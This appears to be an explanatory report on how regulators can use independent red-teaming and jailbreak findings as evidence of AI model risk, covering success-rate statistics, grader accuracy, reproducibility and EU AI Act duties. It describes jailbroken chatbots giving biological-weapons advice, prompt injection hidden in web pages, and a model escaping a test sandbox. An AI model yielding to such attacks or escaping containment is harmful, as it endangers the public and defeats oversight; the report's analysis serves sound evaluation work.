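# Outside Adversarial Findings as Evidence of AI Model Risk in Regulation

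## What outside adversarial findings are and how a regulator could use them

An outside adversarial finding is a report, by someone independent of an AI developer, that deliberate testing made the developer's model behave in a harmful or forbidden way. University groups, security companies and individual scientists produce such reports, usually by testing products that anyone can buy or download. Developers also test their own models, and they know far more about them than any outsider does. A regulator therefore has to decide how much weight to give an outsider's report as evidence of risk, and what kind of decision it can justify.

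In an invented case, four university researchers buy ordinary access to a widely used chatbot. They have no contract with its developer, and nobody has asked them to test it. The developer's published rules forbid the model to help with biological weapons, and safeguards normally make it refuse. The team makes 400 attempts to get round those safeguards. Using written criteria, a biologist on the team judges that 12 of the answers contain prohibited help. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour according to a stated grader, is 3 per cent. The team sends its report to the developer and a regulator. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used such answers to make anything.

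Real cases look much like this. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard got two Kimi models, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays BBC reporting. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later and published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot then began an internal review and told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That reply and Mindgard's finding can both be true, since a model that refuses most harmful requests may still answer some, as in the invented case, where 388 of the 400 attempts failed.

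### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and the legal terms

Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an opponent would. The US standards agency NIST describes it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Because the entry says "often", the definition can also cover the university team, which works without the developers.

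A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Some jailbreaks are long and technical, and others are little more than a pretext. An adversarial finding can also come from questions that involve no trick. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probes leading chatbots. He sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist, but he often plays a version of himself, a scientist with questions about viruses, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

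The legal vocabulary comes mainly from the European Union's AI Act. Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The models behind chatbots are examples. The Act calls the chatbot itself a "system", meaning the model plus whatever the company has built around it, such as input and output filters. Outsiders usually test the system, while the duties that matter most here fall on the model's "provider", the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Findings about a system can still be relevant to those duties. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary EU code that developers can follow to show compliance, applies only to models, but its signatories accept that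 assessing a model's risks should include the software around it, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. It covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where the harm can spread at scale. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also place a model in that class on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

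The term clearly covers biological weapons. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions chemical and biological risks, including ways a model might lower the barriers to developing a weapon. It also lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, and a jailbreak demonstrates roughly that. So the team's report concerns a matter the law covers. The size of the risk remains uncertain, because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a count of 12 answers measures neither directly.

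### Who does the testing

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel arrange evaluations by the evaluator's distance from the developer. The developer's own staff run first-party tests, people under contract to the developer run second-party tests, and people with no contract run third-party tests. Longpre and Appel add that there are grey areas all along this range.

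An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. According to The Star, the chatbot explained to him how to make a dangerous pathogen resist treatment, and then how to release the pathogen. The company added some safeguards afterwards, but Relman thought they were insufficient. He has not named the chatbot because he signed a confidentiality agreement, so a regulator could do very little with his account.

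Public exercises fall somewhere in the middle. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that the organisation Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner ran at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024. The testers came from outside, but four model owners had applied to take part and submitted the models or applications themselves, and the organisers told the testers which six categories of risk to look for. Esvelt is also hard to place, because he probes chatbots on his own initiative but has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI.

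Assessors who are more independent of the developer are more credible but have less access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who open non-public information to assessors usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Assessors without such ties may have no conflict of interest, but they often see too little to judge the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for audits with deep access, so it focuses on what outsiders miss, though it accepts that tests without privileged access have value. Assessors who are independent of the developer can also have interests of their own. Mindgard, for example, sells AI security testing, so a striking result is good advertising for the company.

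Unsolicited findings, which come from people with neither a contract nor an invitation, are the hardest for a regulator to handle. The law can require a developer to run in-house and contracted tests, keep records and hand them over, but it cannot reach the university team's work through the developer in this way. Nobody agreed the method beforehand, the developer may dispute everything about it, and the researchers may have broken the product's terms of use to get their result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith, which suggests that researchers fear both. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers do not report the flaws they find. Yet unsolicited findings are clearly useful to a supervisor because the developer had the least influence over them.

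### Flaw, incident and breach

In this report, a flaw means that someone can make a model fail, an incident means that harm has occurred, and a breach means that a company has broken the law. Any one of these can exist without the others, though discussions of AI safety often conflate them.

The 12 answers are evidence of a flaw, though even that can be disputed. When the New York Times showed developers conversations about biology with their chatbots, the companies replied that the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an "enormous difference between a model producing plausible-sounding text" and giving someone the means to act. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who read the transcripts for the newspaper, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". The disagreement is partly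 about whether a safeguard failed, which a reader can settle by comparing the transcript with the developer's own rules. It is also about whether the failure matters, which one or more biologists would have to judge.

An incident requires an event in the world. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

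- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The university team's test did not lead to a serious incident. It is closer to a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not, though even that category is an awkward fit for a controlled test that nobody tried to exploit. The New York Times article also reports a case from India that may fit better. Police in Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting an attack and trying to extract the poison ricin, and an investigator said that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. If the police are right, that was a near miss. It is less clear whether it involved a flaw, since OpenAI said that the man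 had asked for information already accessible online.

In everyday usage, "incident" has a looser meaning than it does in the Act. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), about a model that got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. The entry calls this an incident, although it notes that no direct harm occurred.

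Whether a developer is in breach of the AI Act depends on what it did. Article 55 gives the providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models), and keep the model adequately secure. The article does not require a model that nobody can jailbreak. A developer might test carefully, find the same weakness the university team found, reduce it as far as it reasonably could, and still sell a model that gives 12 bad answers in 400 attempts. Another might do no adversarial testing and be in breach even though no outsider had found a weakness. Similarly, a serious incident does not necessarily mean there was a breach. Signatories of the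 Code of Practice recognise that reporting one "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

### Lead, support and proof

How a regulator can use the team's report depends on how much it wants to rely on it. The least demanding use is as a lead, a reason to start asking questions. The regulator might write to the developer, ask to see its test records, or look for someone able to repeat the test. A lead only has to be plausible and specific enough to check. If it turns out to be wrong, the regulator has wasted some correspondence and staff time. Mindgard's finding worked as a lead, except that the questions that got Moonshot's attention came from a broadcaster rather than a regulator.

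A finding can also serve as one piece of evidence among several. If the developer's internal records show the same weakness before release, or a second team gets similar answers by its own methods, the 12 answers strengthen a conclusion that does not depend on them alone. How alarming the answers are does not determine how much they add. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a red-team result's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between rival hypotheses, not on success in attacking the model. A dozen such answers from 400 determined attempts are weak evidence about this model in particular if nearly any model, even a well-protected one, would give as many, but much stronger evidence if a well-protected model would almost never give way. The report alone does not show which is the case.

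The most demanding use of a finding is as proof, where a sanction such as a fine depends on it. The developer then has a strong reason to challenge every step of the evidence, and the means to do so. It can dispute whether the answers came from this model, in the version then on sale, whether the biologist was right about all 12, and whether anyone else can get the same result. Even if the finding withstands these challenges, it shows what the model did, whereas the duties in Article 55 concern what the company did, and the best evidence of that is usually in the company's own files. An outside finding alone will therefore seldom prove a breach. It might come close if the developer had assured the regulator that its safeguards stopped a particular kind of request, and the finding showed that at the time they did not.

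A regulator can use the same report in all of these ways at different stages. The university team's report might begin as a lead, become support once a government laboratory has repeated the test, and end as one exhibit in a case built mostly on the developer's documents. If the regulator held every report to the standard of proof from the start, it would discard warnings that took little effort to obtain. But fines based only on leads would be unjustified and would probably be overturned in court.

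### Who might receive a finding

The developer is the obvious first recipient of a report, since it can change its model and its filters. Such changes are less effective for an open-weight model such as Kimi, because they don't reach copies people have already downloaded. Other developers may need the report too. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, and that researchers who do report flaws tend to tell only one company.

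On the public side, a finding might go to the AI Office, a national authority, an incident database, or a journalist. It might also go to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models but usually can't enforce rules. Longpre and Appel say researchers are unsure what to report, when, and to whom. They propose a central office to receive reports and pass them on to everyone affected, including government agencies. Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper behind their proposal also urges governments to explore their own disclosure frameworks.

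Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, but it places no obligation on the university team. A regulator received the team's report only because the four researchers chose to send it.

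## What a successful attack shows about a model's risk

The university team's report shows that a chatbot produced text 12 times out of 400 that a biologist judged to be prohibited help with biological weapons. Several more things must be true before a regulator can conclude that the model is dangerous. The text must be harmful in substance as well as in tone, be accurate and complete enough to use, and give a person something they could not easily find elsewhere. Somebody must also be willing and able to act on it, and the harm they could do must be serious.

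These conditions combine roughly by multiplication, so if one is close to zero, the risk is too, however often the attack works. The risk can still matter when every other factor is small if the possible harm is enormous. The attack success rate is mainly evidence about the earliest conditions, and even there it is easy to misread.

### Reading a rate of 3 per cent

Another 400 attempts might have produced 8 successes, or 17. Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty with a confidence interval. For a proportion p from n attempts, the Wilson interval, which works well when successes are few, has the end points

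(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, it runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent. The interval allows only for chance. It does not allow for mistakes by the biologist, or for the possibility that the team's prompts were unusually clever or unusually clumsy.

An attack with a 3 per cent success rate is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 3 per cent and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 per cent. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval for p gives 58 and 93 per cent.

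Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the team tried 20 approaches 20 times each, and all 12 successes came from one of them. That approach works 60 per cent of the time and the other 19 apparently never work, but the overall rate is still 3 per cent. Someone who picks an approach at random and repeats it 50 times has about a 5 per cent chance of success, while someone who has heard which approach works has an 84 per cent chance within two attempts. Real attackers' chances also rise as they learn from refusals and fall when developers close suspicious accounts. A regulator therefore needs the successes broken down by approach, because the same total could come from one reliable approach or from many that rarely work.

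Repeating a harmful request can be enough for it to succeed, even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an old and small open-weight model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each in their original wording. A fairly strict automated grader counted at least one success for half of the requests. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

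Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such rare failures from small samples. They work with the "elicitation probability" of a query, meaning the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk usually lies in the few queries where this chance is highest. The method has three steps:

- Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p).
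- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
- Extend the line to estimate the worst query in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their forecasts of the single worst query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The forecasts depend on a line fitted to ten data points, so chance can skew them, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The method also assumes that test queries resemble the queries the model will later receive, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. It can help a developer identify which of 388 failed prompts might eventually work, but it can't forecast the risk from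 an approach that nobody has tried.

### Comparing one rate with another

A developer might reply to the university team that its own tests found a rate of 0.1 per cent, or that a competitor's model does worse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons are meaningless. They say two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate can sensibly be compared and both measurements are valid.

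Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, in which the first method scored 0.89 and the second 0.31. For the first method, the experimenters generated 392 answers to each harmful request and counted a success if the highest-scoring answer passed. For the second, they generated one answer per request. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a related model without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 per cent on that model, though with a different grader.

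A high success rate is also weak evidence about a model's safety when the requests are not clearly harmful. The same 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

A public competition in 2025 shows how much the choice of denominator can change the result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. For a month, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. The agents were built on 22 models and attacked in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than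 62,000 succeeded. Automated graders judged the attempts first, and experts could review appeals.

Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4 per cent per attempt. The organisers instead divided successes by user sessions and reported an average of 12.7 per cent. Participants got every model to show every forbidden behaviour they targeted, so the rate per behaviour was 100 per cent. All three figures are correct. The rate per attempt is relevant to how much effort an attacker needs, and the rate per behaviour is relevant to whether any of the safeguards could be relied on.

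The success rate in the competition also depended on how the attack reached the agent. Instructions typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, while instructions hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1 per cent. An outsider who tested only the chat window would have missed the more successful kind of attack.

### Whether the answers are really harmful

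Someone has to decide which answers count as successes. The university team used a biologist, but a study with thousands of answers usually relies on software, and early software was often bad at this. Some programs searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without them as a success.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how misleading phrase-matching can be as a measure of an attack's success. An earlier paper had claimed a 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into a little-used language. When Souly and colleagues tried to repeat this, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging how specific and how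 convincing it is. Phrase-matching overstated the human scores by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT.

Poor grading can still inflate an attack's success rate, although better graders exist. In 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models. One attack, which used translation, had a success rate of 96.0 per cent when graded by phrase-matching but 2.7 per cent when another model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. Of 50 answers they checked from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled. JADES, a newer grader that breaks each request into smaller questions, came first, matching the human labels on 92.3 and 95.2 per cent of answers. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5 and 93.0 per cent. One of the two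 sets came from the makers of JADES, but JADES also came first on the other.

Accuracy above 90 per cent may still be inadequate when true successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a is the true success rate, the rate a study should expect to measure is

(true-positive rate × a) + (false-positive rate × (1 − a))

Suppose the biologist recognises 90 per cent of the harmful answers but wrongly marks 2 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful. A measured rate of 3 per cent then implies a true rate of about 1.1 per cent, and roughly 8 of the 12 "successes" are harmless answers. With a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, the true number could be zero. JADES had a false-positive rate of 3.9 per cent on the harder of Mu's two sets, although plain refusals, which probably make up most of the 388 failures, are easier to grade. Grader error can also distort comparisons.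 Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50 per cent and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

A regulator can manage this problem, because a second biologist can read 12 answers in perhaps a day. A rate based on 60,000 automated judgements is harder to correct.

Graders also disagree because they define success differently. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions. The most lenient counts any answer that isn't a refusal, since the model has broken its developer's policy even if the content is wrong. The strictest requires the answer to be relevant, factually correct, in the right order and complete enough to act on. A regulator can use the lenient definition to check whether a safeguard works as the developer described it,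 but needs something close to the strict one to judge danger.

### Whether a jailbroken model answers well

Even a correct-looking answer may be worse than the model could have given. Souly and colleagues noticed that the jailbreaks which were best at overcoming refusals also tended to make models less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the effect in a way that avoided having to judge weapons advice. They made models refuse ordinary questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

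(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

One jailbreak method reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92 per cent, while others reduced it by almost nothing. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how good the resulting answers were, so a high success rate doesn't show that the answers are useful. They also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

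That last result no longer holds for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks came from experienced outside testers. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance on average, but Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7 per cent. Opus 4.6 lost just 2 per cent under the strongest jailbreak. Across all the models, losses were larger on the test that demanded the most reasoning (21.8 per cent) than on one that mostly tested recall (12.0 per cent). A preliminary experiment with an agent task found a loss of 40 per cent.

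The benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, so they only partly measure whether a model can guide someone through a long laboratory procedure. Even so, the study weakens a common defence against outside findings, that a jailbroken model is too confused to be useful. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this defence when arguing that a model is safe. A regulator should accept it only if the developer can show that the particular answers are bad.

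### How well safeguards held in 2026

In tests in July 2026, leading models differed widely in how easily they could be jailbroken. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies and published the results in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 known components, and had experts assemble another 500. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

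| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random ones | From 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These results make an outside finding more informative. When two companies can block a whole set of common attacks, a third can't easily say that such failures are unavoidable. But the zeros don't rule out successful attacks. With 0 successes in 1,000, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the success rate still reaches about 0.4 per cent, and there are more than 100 million possible combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though these are often more powerful. They say that passing their test does not make a model secure.

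### What the answer adds

If a library book contains the same information, a chatbot that repeats it has added little to the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built this thought into a method for assessing "marginal risk", the additional risk that a technology creates compared with what already exists. They were writing about models whose weights anyone can download, but the reasoning applies to any model. They ask an analyst to:

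1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. describe the risk that exists without the model
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence of the marginal risk
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with it
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They wrote that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not by themselves show an increased risk. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

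The university team's report covers part of the first step and none of the rest. The developer could fairly ask what the same biologist would have found with a search engine in the same time. In 2024 that was a strong objection for biology, since Kapoor and colleagues could cite two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet. But Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. All the tasks were done at a computer, so it is uncertain how much the advantage would carry over to laboratory work.

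The choice of baseline can determine how much risk a model appears to add. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use different baselines, some of which shift over time, and that this could allow a "boiling frog" rise in risk. Each new model might add little to the one before while the total keeps growing. If Grok and Gemini were already easy to jailbreak, as the FAR.AI results suggest, a third weak model added little to what an attacker could get, and its developer could use that as a defence. But the developers of Grok and Gemini could use the same defence by pointing to each other, and no one would have to fix anything. A regulator can avoid this by comparing each model with a world without such models, as Zhang's study does, or with the best-protected model on the market.

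### Whether anyone would do it, and how bad it could be

A transcript doesn't show how many people want to build a weapon, or how many of them would succeed. Past plots give a rough idea. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a database of 387 plots in which people apparently intended to release a chemical agent. About 55 per cent led to the use of an agent, but only 11, or about 3 per cent, caused 100 or more casualties. Poor knowledge may be one reason so few plots caused that many casualties, so better advice could still make a difference.

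Developers can try to model these later steps. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates a jailbreak disabling an assistant's safeguards and estimates how this changes a misuser's chance of success. The developer can then compare the resulting risk with a threshold set in advance. The simulation assumes that the release of a jailbreak does not change how often people attempt misuse, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely publicized. Because the simulation makes such assumptions explicit, a regulator can challenge them. The regulator can also use outside findings as evidence of how likely the safeguards are to fail, which is one of the inputs to the risk estimate.

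Some researchers would object that this arithmetic misses the purpose of adversarial testing. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs. Jones and colleagues point out that for the gravest risks a single failure can be catastrophic. Kaur explains that reproducing a harmful output shows that a model can produce it, but no number of clean tests can show that the model cannot.

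This objection is most convincing where the output leads almost directly to harm. When an agent sends a patient's records to a stranger or makes an unauthorised payment, the output is itself the harm, and one successful attack may be enough. Gray Swan has continued to run competitions on this kind of failure. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held six rounds with UK and US government institutes between late 2025 and August 2026, using scenarios that involve irreversible actions such as destroying data.

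Much more has to happen after a model answers before a biological weapon can cause harm, and a successful attack shows only that the first step is possible. But regulators can't wait for statistics on the later steps, because calculating a rate would require many catastrophes. They should look hardest at the most dangerous answer the team obtained. One complete and correct protocol that a novice could not have found elsewhere would be more worrying than 12 vague ones, even though the attack success rate would be 0.25 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

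## Reporting a finding so that others can reproduce it

A regulator will usually want someone else to repeat the test before relying on the university team's report. Suppose a government laboratory sends the team's prompts to the chatbot 50 times and gets nothing harmful. The developer might then ask the regulator to drop the matter, but the team may still be right. Two tests of what looks like the same product can differ in many ways, and 50 attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of 3 per cent.

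### Why a true finding may not repeat

A chatbot builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness. One cause is the way providers process requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

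The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a new reporting form, notes that users of online services often can't see which version of a model they are using.

Other changes don't alter the model itself. Developers usually give a chatbot hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, and many filter its inputs and outputs. If a new filter stops the team's attack, the chatbot is safer, but the model may be as vulnerable as before, and another company's product built on it might still give the harmful answers.

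Two people can have different versions of a product on the same day. One may pay for a more capable model, live in another country, or belong to a group on which the developer is testing a new filter. The developer may have restricted one account after suspicious requests. A laboratory that connects through the programming interface (API) instead of the website may not encounter the website's hidden instructions. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, version, access route and location, but most of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey had a specific field only for the model's name.

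The team can keep the exact copy of an open-weight model it tested, which removes some of these problems. But companies that host such models may compress them to save computing power, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

Settings can affect which prompts work as well as how many. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated harmful requests at different temperatures, the average success rate per attempt stayed around 20 per cent over most of the range. But at higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A laboratory that tried only the team's 12 successful prompts at a different temperature might therefore see few successes even if the overall rate were the same. Models may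 also behave differently when the input suggests a test, as a laboratory's tidy batch of prompts easily could.

The laboratory might get equally harmful answers but count them differently. For example, its biologist might count only a complete protocol, while the team's biologist counted any prohibited help. To check for this, each biologist could grade the answers the other had graded, without seeing the other's marks.

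A developer that quickly patches the chatbot in response to the team's report can make the finding impossible to repeat, so a failed re-run may be a sign that the report was useful. The laboratory can try reworded prompts to see whether the patch fixed the weakness or only blocked the prompts in the report. The regulator can ask for access to the old version, or for the developer's records of the team's conversations. If the developer still has those records, they will show whether the chatbot gave the 12 answers, without anyone having to obtain them again.

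When researchers can match the original conditions, published attacks reproduce fairly well. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated 30 published jailbreaks with the same models, requests and settings, and with the same graders where feasible. Their success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The overall average is probably slightly inflated, because they tried again to improve any result that fell more than 10 points short but did not revisit any that came out too high. They also had the original code for 22 of the 30 attacks, whereas a laboratory re-testing a chatbot may not know which model the original team used.

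### How large a re-run has to be

By the earlier calculation, 50 independent attempts at a true rate of 3 per cent all fail about 22 per cent of the time, so more than one laboratory in five would see no success at all. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, the chance that n attempts all fail, 0.97^n, must be no more than 0.05. The laboratory therefore needs

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.97 ≈ 98.4

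which means 99 attempts. If the true rate were 1.7 per cent, the lower end of the team's confidence interval, it would need 175.

The regulator can also work out how far a failed re-run should change its mind. Suppose it was 80 per cent sure that the attack works 3 per cent of the time, and thinks the only alternative is that the attack never works. It should still be 47 per cent sure after 50 failed attempts, but only 16 per cent sure after 99 and about 1 per cent sure after 200. Even 200 failures are evidence only about the chatbot as it was on the day of the re-run, and a patch may have changed it since the team's test.

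A re-run with one success in 100 attempts would not show that the rate had fallen from 3 per cent, because about 19 per cent of 100-attempt re-runs would give one success or none even if the rate were unchanged.

A detailed report can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in a re-run. In the earlier example, where all 12 successes came from a single approach that worked 60 per cent of the time, four attempts with that approach have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. However, 60 per cent may be too high if the team tried 20 approaches and picked the best one afterwards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to refine their prompts on one set of test items and report results from another, and calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The team could follow this advice by trying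 its best approach on new questions before sending the report.

### The Code's three tests of rigour

A regulator could judge the university team's work by a standard in the EU's Code of Practice, although the standard does not bind the team. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code about systemic risk, requires developers who sign up to ensure that their main model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

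Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. Evidence of it includes a large enough sample, disclosed settings, repeated runs under different conditions, and precautions against biased grading. The team made 400 attempts and used written criteria, but one of its own members graded every answer. Having a second biologist from outside the team grade the answers would probably improve the report more than making another 400 attempts.

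External validity means that the results are a suitable proxy for what the model does outside the test. An evaluator may show it by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. The team does fairly well because it used ordinary accounts on the public product. But a group that includes a biologist may ask better questions than most people who would misuse the chatbot.

The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on them. "Consistent" can't mean "identical" for a chatbot. A laboratory that got two successes in 100 attempts would have reproduced the team's 12 in 400. According to the European Commission, an evaluator may show reproducibility by, for example:

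- successful peer review, or reproduction by independent third parties
- securely releasing to the AI Office enough of the test data, code and documentation, including the test environment and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities
- using publicly available APIs, technical standards and tools

These are alternatives, so a developer may be able to show reproducibility even if nobody has repeated its test. Peer review is weaker evidence than an independent reproduction, since reviewers usually read a study without re-running it. It would be odd for a regulator to accept a developer's evaluation based on its documentation but dismiss the university team's report because nobody had reproduced it yet.

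A reproducible test can also be wrong. The phrase-matching graders described earlier make the same mistakes every time, so two laboratories that use them could agree on a badly inflated success rate.

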